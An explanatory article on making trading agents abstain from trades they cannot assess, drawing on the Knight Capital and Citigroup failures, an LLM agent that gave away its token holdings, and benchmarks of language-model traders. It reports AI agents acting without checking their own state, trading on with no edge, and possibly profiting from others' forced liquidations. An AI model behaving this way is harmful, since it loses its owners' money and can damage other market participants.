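# Training autonomous trading agents to refrain from trades whose consequences they cannot assess

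## What is a trading agent, and what does it mean for one to hold back?

A trading agent is software that decides on and sends orders to buy or sell in a financial market without a person approving each one. Banks, pension funds and hedge funds have used such software for decades, mostly to split large orders into small ones or to react to prices faster than a person could. Since 2026, customers of several retail brokers have also been able to run agents that use large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Any of these programs may eventually face market conditions unlike any its designers tested, and most will keep sending orders unless someone has arranged for them to stop. Training an agent to hold back means teaching it to recognise such conditions and then skip the trade, make it smaller or refer it to a person. Much of the difficulty is in defining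 those conditions precisely.

### One trade in numbers

Suppose an agent trades ether, a cryptocurrency, through a perpetual future, which is a contract that follows the price of ether and has no expiry date. The highest offer to buy is $1,999.50, and the lowest offer to sell is $2,000.50. The agent sends a market order, which takes the best price available, to buy five contracts of one ether each, and pays $2,000.50 per contract. A limit order would instead name the worst acceptable price and wait. After the purchase, the account has a position of about $10,000. A position is what an account holds or owes in an asset, and therefore its exposure to price changes.

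The seller is probably a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes a buying and a selling price and earns the gap between them, the spread. If the agent sold the five contracts back a second later at the same quotes, it would lose $5 to the spread. The broker also charges a fee. According to 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, the American retail broker Robinhood set its fee for perpetual futures at one basis point (0.01%) per trade until the end of 2026, which is about $1 each for the purchase and the sale here. The round trip costs $7, so ether has to rise by $1.40 before the agent earns anything.

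The edge of a trade is its expected profit after costs, given what is true of the market. If ether will on average rise by $4 before the agent sells, the edge is about $13. If the agent forecasts a $4 rise but the true average is $1, the edge is minus $2. An agent can only estimate its edge, and the estimate can be wrong in ways the agent cannot detect from the estimate itself.

Leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, multiplies the losses from such errors. According to 卜, Robinhood caps leverage at ten times for bitcoin and ether and three times for six other coins. At ten times, $1,000 backs a $10,000 position in ether, so a one per cent fall in the price takes a tenth of the backing and a ten per cent fall would take all of it. The platform would liquidate the position, meaning close it by force, before the price fell that far.

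Market makers risk losing money to anyone who reacts to news before they can change their quotes. The Information, a technology news outlet, has suggested that this could make orders from AI agents harder to profit from, but that agents with easily anticipated strategies might be more attractive customers than people. Both could be true of different agents, and the owner of a predictable agent would lose money to the market maker.

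### Three kinds of agent

A fixed-rule algorithm turns market data into orders through conditions that a programmer or customer wrote in advance. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the example of buying $100 of a certain stock every time its price drops by 2% or more within a day. The rule contains no condition about why the price fell, so a routine dip, a faulty price feed and a looming bankruptcy all trigger the same purchase. Such an algorithm holds back only if someone has written a condition that stops the trade. Software of this general type has handled most trading in US shares since about 2010.

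A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step of training, it receives a description of the market, chooses an action such as buying, selling or waiting, and receives a numerical reward, typically the profit or loss that followed. The training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the function from descriptions to actions, to favour actions that earned more reward. The finished policy yields an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

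Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Confidence*, compared the two designs on five US stock indices across four recessions between 1990 and 2020. A rule-based agent that traded on a statistical price forecast lost 22% on average, while a standard reinforcement-learning agent gained 3%. A third agent, which also received running estimates of uncertainty, gained 22%. The tests replayed historical prices, and the five indices move closely together, so the comparison has fewer independent cases than it appears to. The third agent's return also doesn't show that it declined trades it could not judge, because the estimates were one more input to its policy and it was not required to stop when they were high. Trading firms seldom publish which of their live systems learn in this way, and most of the public evidence comes from replays like this one.

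A language-model agent acts by writing text. The customer gives an instruction in plain English, and the model writes a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model continues writing requests until it has finished. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools in an early, stocks-only version. The agent could fetch quotes for up to 20 stocks, look up its positions, simulate an order to see any warnings, place the order and cancel it. In this design, holding back means not writing the request that places an order.

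Robinhood is the largest example of current use. In May 2026 it let technically minded customers connect outside agents to a dedicated account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. On 29 September it announced agents inside its own app for customers without technical skills. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million and watched a demonstration in which the user picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and could then type anything from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a multi-step strategy. A further feature, Loops, will let customers leave a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight.

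The sums in agent accounts are still small. On 27 October Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the in-app version was working and that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. That is less than 0.1% of the platform's assets. Robinhood (2026) had counted over 150,000 such accounts in September, which suggests an average of about $1,700 per account. The company also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but fetching a quote counts as using a tool, so the number of trades must be far lower.

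Robinhood's in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default. Because the customer makes the decision, the software is not a trading agent in the strict sense until the customer turns that setting off. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) lists ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro among other brokers that let customers connect outside agents.

### Ways of holding back

The simplest way for an agent to hold back is to skip the trade, but it can do so for two different reasons. If the agent forecasts a $1 rise in ether, finds that costs would cancel the gain and sends no order, it has judged the trade and found it bad. Abstention is narrower and means not opening a trade because the agent cannot judge it well enough, even though its forecast, taken at face value, shows a $13 gain. The difference matters for training or testing abstention because the two decisions look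 the same in the agent's orders.

An agent can also hold back by making smaller trades. Trading one contract instead of five cuts the loss from a mistake to a fifth, and the agent doesn't have to decide outright whether it understands the market. But small losses add up if the agent trades often. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release text for employees testing the product, allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. An agent that bought and sold one contract every minute, losing an average of 40 cents each time, would lose $576 in a day, more than half of the $1,000 in the example.

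An agent that acts as a market maker cannot hold back by doing nothing, because its limit orders remain open offers that anyone with fresher news can accept. It has to cancel its quotes, which requires working software and a working connection at a moment when something may have gone wrong. A retail customer can face a similar problem. Under the employee agreement, pausing or disabling the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

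Closing an existing position is harder still. The agent must pay the spread and the fee again and send an order into a market it cannot judge, but keeping the position leaves the account exposed to that market. With ten times leverage, neither choice is a safe default, so a rule such as "when in doubt, do nothing" is not a sensible guide for positions the agent already holds.

The remaining option is to ask a person, which helps if the person has time to answer and understands the situation better than the agent does. Adoni reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. Her objection has little force for an agent that checks the market once each morning, but it is close to decisive for one that trades every minute while its owner sleeps.

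### What the agent may fail to assess

So far we have considered only the account's own losses, and even these depend on how the agent's order affects the price. Suppose sellers offer only two contracts at $2,000.50 and the next three at $2,003. The agent's order for five then costs $7.50 more than the quoted price implied, and an edge of $13 shrinks to $5.50. A large enough order would eliminate it. Historical prices do not move in response to a simulated purchase, so an agent trained on them alone gets no experience of this effect.

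An agent's trades can also cause losses to other people. A large sale can push the price down far enough to liquidate someone else's leveraged position, and that forced sale pushes the price down further. The agent that started the slide may profit from it. If its reward is its own profit and loss, training does not discourage this outcome and may encourage it. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do, but a customer watching the account balance would not see other people's losses.

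Many agents acting alike could do harm that none of them would do alone. Roberts suggests that agents could move into or out of an asset together, and Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with agent connections allow Claude to connect. Agents that share a model may still trade differently, since in the public trading contests Adoni describes, models made very different decisions even under the same instructions. But an agent that can see only its own account cannot find out how many others are about to send the same order. Runaway algorithms have already harmed their owners and the wider market, and some rules for brokers and trading firms exist because of them.

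### Known odds and unknown odds

Risk itself is not the problem. Suppose that, in a record of several thousand similar trades, a certain purchase gains $30 six times in ten and loses $35 the rest of the time. It often loses money but gains $4 on average. Whether to make the purchase, and how large to make it, depends on how much loss the owner can bear. Ordinary limits on position size handle this reasonably well, and an agent that refused every trade of this sort would hardly trade at all.

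Now suppose the same agent estimates a 60% chance of a gain on a morning when a major exchange has frozen withdrawals, an event with no counterpart in its data. The figure looks the same as before, but no past trades support it, so any calculation based on it, including how much to trade, is also unreliable. Only this second kind of trade calls for abstention. The owner has to set a limit on trades with known odds, but when the odds are unknown, the agent must first detect that its own estimate is unreliable. The owner would still want to know whether the 60% was based on thousands of trades or none, even if a strict Bayesian might be right that one can always assign some probability and that 60% is as good as any other.

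Economists call the second situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Li and colleagues describe it as risk to which nobody can assign probabilities because there is no precedent, and they class it as a form of epistemic uncertainty. This kind of uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model can reduce it, whereas the randomness in the $30-or-$35 trade would remain even for a perfect model. The classification is a little awkward for a trader, because the agent has to decide before the event and the data that would reduce the uncertainty may arrive only afterward.

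A common source of such ignorance is distribution shift, a change in the market that makes current data unlike the data the model was trained on. Li and colleagues describe an agent trained while prices were rising that then faces a sudden fall. Robinhood's plan to open trading in selected US shares at weekends will create another shift, because an agent trained on weekday prices has no record of how those shares trade on a Saturday. Shift and epistemic uncertainty often occur together, but an agent can have too little data on a rarely traded coin even if its market has not changed, and a real shift can turn out to be harmless. Saturday trading might be much like Friday evening trading, for example, but the agent cannot determine from weekday data whether it will be.

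## What happened when automated traders kept going?

The best-documented failures of automated trading began with software faults or typing mistakes, not unusual market conditions. At Knight Capital in 2012, an incomplete software update caused the system to send millions of unwanted orders. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader typed a number into the wrong box. In February 2026, an AI agent lost its record of what it owned and gave everything away. Each time, evidence available before or during the event showed that the system had gone wrong, but the system kept going. The cases differ in where that evidence was and whether the software making the decision could have used it.

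### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent some of its orders through a router called SMARS, which received a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm, for example to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the fullest reconstruction of how this process went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

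SMARS still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares traded and halted the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another point in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

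In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and on that server the flag still activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

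The first evidence of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously for each flagged parent order, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send this information to SMARS. From 212 small customer orders, the defective code produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion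 of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning them.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) reported in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, and that volume on the exchange reached about six times its recent average at 9:58. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account for trades that the system could not match to any unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. A separate control on prices did not apply because Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened.

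Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders on those servers then activated Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Many trading firms have a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, triggered by their profits and losses, but it did not cover the router.

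Accounts differ on who ended the episode. The SEC says Knight stopped the orders, while unnamed Wall Street Journal sources, quoted on Slashdot, said the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

Knight first put its loss at $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* later reported losses of $457.6 million from the trades alone and $461.1 million in total. Five days after the event, Knight issued $400 million of new shares (Knight Capital, 2012). The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty. Other investors also gained or lost money. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, so other investors traded those stocks at prices that Knight's error had distorted.

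### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A person at Citigroup made the error, and an algorithm then carried it out. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each reconstructed the morning's events in a *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the form created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

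The trader did check the size, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. The soft block on the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. It should have displayed that value, but because of the missing price it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader dismissed the soft blocks without scrolling down, then clicked OK on a final confirmation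 that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.

Traders had good reason to expect false alarms. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, the trader involved said this pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits, according to the PRA. Internal auditors also found that year that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. Similarly, Robinhood customers who approve each of their agent's trades will probably stop reading the requests if nearly all of them are harmless.

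The remaining orders went to an algorithm that splits each one into small pieces and trades them through the day, in proportion to the usual volume. It performed as Citigroup expected. Nothing in its design required it to test whether the order made sense. The FCA traced what happened to the original basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
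| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began trading, then suspended by other controls | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In about 14 minutes, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales, but the sales very likely contributed substantially to it.

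One of the controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On the day, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

The people who might have intervened did not realise that their own firm was causing the fall. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders but did not escalate them. While the market was falling, that desk was phoning other traders in the firm and reading newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the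 trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a risk screen for another reason. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose, but it showed a growing position of $800 million in the opposite direction.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The two UK regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, which together exceeded the loss. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports that the German regulator also fined the bank's German unit about €13 million over its controls during that month.

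Both UK notices identify the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value as the main gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its threshold was $4 billion. Such a block would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order before the algorithm received any of it. It could still have missed smaller typing errors, since $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A fixed limit has to allow the largest legitimate order, so it is much better at catching extreme errors than smaller ones that are still costly.

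### The mistaken gift, February 2026

In the most recent case, a language-model agent lost money by sending cryptocurrency to someone, not by trading. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, set up the agent on 20 February as a personal experiment. He named it Lobstar Wilde, gave it trading tools and a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency Solana, and told it to make no mistakes. It also had an account on the social network X. Strangers created a crypto token in its name and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet.

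The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sent it to people who begged for money online. On 22 February a man asked for 4 units of Solana, about $320, for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 of the token, looked up its balance, found about 52 million tokens and sent him all of them.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces the error to a crash that morning. The agent had produced a tool request with a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected the whole conversation, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent's files on disk survived, including descriptions of its personality and tools, but only the old conversation had mentioned that its wallet already held 52 million tokens. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts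 before compressing a long conversation, but a crash skips this step.

Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. From them it picked up its habit of sending gifts, but it didn't learn how much its wallet held. When it checked the wallet after the purchase, it treated the entire balance as what it had just bought.

If 52 million tokens were worth about $450,000, then $300 would have bought around 35,000 of them, so the balance was about 1,500 times too large. Comparing the balance with the price just paid, or checking it before the purchase, would have exposed the error, but neither the agent nor the software around it did either.

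The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. pashpashpash puts them at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) attributes the widely repeated figure of $250,000 to the agent's own post. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. A patient seller might have got more, and publicity later pushed the price up. The agent's fees from trading in the token also rose, and its wallet soon held over $300,000. Some traders suspected a stunt. The transfer is recorded on a public ledger, but the explanation for it depends on Pash's reconstruction.

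### Could the agent have stopped itself?

None of these systems lost money by mispredicting where prices were going, so none is a clear example of when to abstain from a trade. This may partly reflect which failures become public, since regulators document malfunctions in detail, while a fund whose model mispredicts an unfamiliar market just reports a bad quarter. It is still useful to ask what would have happened if each system had continuously estimated its own uncertainty and stopped when the estimate was high.

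Such training would have made almost no difference at Knight. The 212 customer orders were ordinary, and an agent that had decided on them would have been right to be confident. The fault was in the software that carried decisions to the exchange. Power Peg made no forecast, so it had nothing to be uncertain about. An agent that compared its actual position with the one it expected would have noticed the problem within seconds. But it would have had to send any instruction to stop through the malfunctioning router, which already kept sending orders after the customer orders were complete.

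Knight needed a check at the point where orders left the router. The SEC suggests comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, and faults Knight for not linking its capital limits to order entry. Knight's existing $2 million limit would have been enough if someone had linked it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have hit the limit almost immediately. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of those positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000.

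The Citigroup case is less clear-cut because either the algorithm or a simple size limit could have stopped the orders. The FCA found that blocking any order above 95% of a share's average daily volume would have cancelled the entire basket, which implies that every order exceeded that limit. An algorithm designed to blend into a day's trading can have little or no data on selling a whole day's volume, so a good estimate of its uncertainty about the effect on prices should have been very high, enough to justify rejecting the orders. But the 95% limit would have rejected them with a single comparison, and Citigroup already applied it to orders that bypassed the algorithm.

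The other was the order form. If an agent had filled it in instead of a person, an index price of −1 should have looked unlike anything in its data. But an agent that checked only the final value would have seen 58 million, as the trader did, and confidently gone ahead. An uncertainty estimate helps here only if it covers the raw inputs as well as the result calculated from them. The agent would also have had to stop outright rather than ask for confirmation, because the request would have gone to the person who had just dismissed several hundred warnings.

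Better self-assessment would have helped most in the case of the mistaken gift. The agent's uncertainty was epistemic, since it could have found the missing fact in the wallet's transaction history. But asking the model how confident it was might not have worked, because the restored conversation showed a purchase followed by a balance, with no sign of an earlier holding. The agent would have needed a more specific habit, such as checking whether it had seen the pre-purchase balance. A $1,000 cap on each transfer would have prevented the loss even if the agent understood nothing about its situation, and would rarely have blocked its usual gifts of a few hundred dollars.

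A trading system can be wrong while its inputs look normal, as happened in a less famous error at Knight. In October 2011, after a weekend test of Knight's disaster recovery, one desk kept using the test data to produce live price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. If the test data resembled ordinary prices, as test data usually does, a model trained on ordinary prices would have produced a low uncertainty estimate. A check on the age of the data would have caught the problem. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

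Outside limits therefore look like the more dependable protection in all these cases, but they can be disabled without anyone noticing. In January 2021, according to the PRA, a Citigroup business team asked its programmers to switch off some checks that duplicated others elsewhere. A software bug also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. That May, an algorithm working on one client's order sent more than a million child orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, until the exchange noticed and Citigroup's staff cancelled the order by hand. The bank's monitoring missed the problem because its alerts came from the disabled control.

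## What do language-model traders do when they have no edge?

Knight lost money because of broken software, and Citigroup because of a mistyped number. A trading agent can also lose money when everything works as designed, because it keeps finding trades that look profitable but aren't. Since late 2025, several groups have given language models real or simulated money to trade and published the results. Few of the models showed any sign of an edge, and most of them kept trading anyway.

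### Six models on Kalshi

Kalshi is a US exchange for contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if Tuesday's high temperature in Miami passes a certain level, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who pays 40 cents makes money on average only if the true chance is far enough above 40% to cover costs. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower can buy the opposite side for about 60 cents.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent gains and losses. It could then search the web, save notes and trade in any of 29 series of contracts. The researchers prompted each model to maximise profit, but also to estimate the chance of each event, calculate the expected profit after fees and trade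 only if this was positive. The software blocked any trade that would put more than 15% of the account into one market.

All six models lost money on Kalshi. The table also gives their results on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they traded during the last four weeks of the test.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
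|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20, early version (xAI) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0 | 0.00% |

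Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of the positions that each model held until the outcome was known, so the models were mostly competing with other traders at forecasting the weather. Grok 4.20 won more than half of its settled positions and still lost a fifth of its money. A contract bought at 60 cents has to pay out more than 60% of the time to be worth buying. The models also closed most positions early, and for most models these early exits lost money on average. Labs have since released stronger models that may forecast better, but those models will also profit only where the market price is wrong.

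An instruction to trade only when the expected profit is positive can fail to stop a model with no edge from trading, because the model applies the rule to its own estimates. Suppose Kalshi prices 100 contracts correctly at 40 cents, and a model's estimates are always wrong by ten percentage points, too high for half of the contracts and too low for the rest. The model estimates a 50% chance for 50 contracts and buys them. It estimates 30% for the other 50, so it buys the opposite side for 60 cents, believing it is worth 70. Before costs, the model expects to make 10 cents on every contract but makes nothing on average, and the rule blocks none of its trades. A less accurate model would expect larger profits, so the rule would restrain it even less.

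Making few trades did not protect an account either. Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades and lost the most, about $24 per trade, compared with $3 for Claude Opus 4.5, which made almost seven times as many. Grok's bets were large, nearly all on the weather, and mostly wrong. Among the other five models, though, those that traded more tended to lose more. It is hard to judge restraint from the number of trades without knowing how much money each one put at risk.

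### Could the models have noticed?

At least one model had clear evidence that it lacked an edge. Gemini 3 Pro's account peaked at $9,981 within a day of the start, just below the initial $10,000, and then declined steadily until mid-February. Every prompt listed the model's recent results and summarized losing patterns to avoid, but it still made 664 trades over the whole test.

Grok 4.20 is harder to judge. In a 23-day run before the main test, it gained 10.9% on 112 trades. By 6 February, after 17 days of correct forecasts, its account in the main test was up 15.5%. On 11 February it lost 9% in just over five hours, when several related positions settled against it together, and it finished the test 31% below its peak. It may have had an edge and lost it, or it may have been lucky from the beginning. A person looking at the account on 6 February would have had good reason to let it keep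 trading, but that would probably have been a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether a model can detect that it has lost its edge and trade less in response. They mention that the decision to keep trading at all contributed to the differences between models after 14 February, but they do not publish trade counts for that period, when all six accounts kept losing money.

The models lost much less on Polymarket, where they searched the whole exchange for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues compare an average loss of 1.1% there with 22.6% on Kalshi, but the individual Kalshi accounts lost 24.0% on average, during a period twice as long. From 15 February to 9 March, which overlaps with most of the Polymarket test, the Kalshi accounts lost a further 10% of their starting capital on average. The gap is therefore smaller than the paper suggests, though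 still large.

The models may have used their freedom on Polymarket to avoid markets they could not judge, which would be a valuable form of restraint. But they also made only a third as many trades per day there, and prices may have been more favourable. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) likewise found, in 50 days of live tests, that models that did well in one market did not reliably do well in another. An agent's record in one market is therefore weak evidence that it has an edge in another.

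### No better than random stocks

An agent can make money on a stock market without skill, by owning shares while prices rise. To separate skill from this effect, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three periods of the US market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the long fall of 2022, and January to November 2026, when prices mostly rose. Six models, from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, could trade shares in 56 large companies every five trading days. The software showed them only headlines published before each decision and charged realistic trading costs.

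Wang then split each run's return into beta and alpha. Beta is roughly what an investor would have earned from the same exposure to the market and to a few broad styles, such as a preference for fast-growing companies. Alpha is the rest of the return, where stock-picking skill should appear. None of 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run lasts only about a year, which is too short to detect anything but enormous skill. The average alpha across runs is a stronger test, and it was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%).

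The individual trades looked no better. Wang replaced the stock in each of the agents' 9,101 trades with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill should on average rank at the 50th percentile among these random versions, and the real agents ranked at the 54th. The stocks they sold beat the S&P 500 by 0.32% over the next five days. Because this comparison leaves out trading costs, fees cannot explain the agents' failure.

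These agents kept a lot of cash, with an average of 44% to 57% of their money in stocks, depending on the period. If the cash was a response to risk, the response came late. The agents had 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020 and 14% at the bottom in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%.

Models appeared to do better in an earlier test. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) let 13 models trade 20 large US stocks with simulated money from March to June 2025. Eight of them beat a portfolio that bought all 20 stocks at the start and kept them, although the paper's abstract says most models struggled to do so. The buy-and-hold portfolio gained 0.4% and the best model 2.5%, with no trading costs. Leads this small over one four-month period are weak evidence of skill, because Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing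 only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average over periods of about a year. *StockBench* reports neither trade counts nor cash held. In a downturn from January to April 2025, every model did worse than buy-and-hold, when staying in cash should have beaten a falling portfolio.

The most widely followed contest is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that each model traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, with no human intervention. AI World reports that six models took part in the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, with identical prompts and the goal of maximising returns relative to risk. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5. Four of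 the six models lost between 42% and 59% of their money in 17 days. The standings don't show how many trades each model made, and Qwen3 Max's 22% gain could easily be luck in a single run that short.

### Inactivity and judgement

Grok 4.1 Fast had the best Polymarket result of the six models in Prediction Arena because it completed no trades there for four weeks. This is hard to attribute to a good sense of its own limits, because in the same weeks it lost money on Kalshi, where it won fewer than one in six of its settled positions. Zhang and colleagues do not say why it completed no trades on Polymarket. It may have found no attractive market, or it may have failed to use the search tools that Polymarket required. It may also have tried to trade and had its orders rejected, which often happened on the exchanges when nobody was offering contracts at the requested price.

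Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of four newer models that traded simulated money for three days in March, shows the opposite pattern. It made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket, where it gained 6.0%. Simulated orders always went through, so a lack of willing sellers cannot explain its inactivity on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an open search for markets suits this model better than a fixed list. That is possible, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% on Polymarket over the same period, and three days are too few to distinguish good decisions from luck.

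An agent shows judgement if it trades when it has an edge and holds back when it has none or cannot tell. If it makes no trades in a market where no edge exists, the reason could be good judgement, a lost connection, a misread tool description or a habit of refusing everything. To tell these apart, a test must include some trades worth making.

Low trade counts are just as ambiguous. In four of the runs in which Wang hid company names and dates, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, made only one trade in a year. It usually bought one stock and held it, which looks more like a failure to engage with the task than like caution. Claude Haiku 5.5 made only four trades in about 50 opportunities during the fall of 2022 and gained 1.4%, while an S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%. In the rising market of 2026 it made 66 trades. A model using judgement would behave roughly this way, but so would one that moved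 to cash whenever its prompt labelled the market as risky, as Wang's prompts did. Wang ran it only once per period under these conditions, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Making no trades is also different from having nothing at stake. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, recorded how often six models went without trading while cryptocurrency prices fell in the first half of November 2025:

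| Model | Share of time with no trade | Return |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −12.2% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 44% | −14.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 44% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | −18.6% |

A cryptocurrency index lost 14.3% over the same period. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash spent the largest share of the time without trading, yet both lost more than the index because they held coins while prices fell. DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model to beat the index, limited its losses by holding up to 41% of its account in cash.

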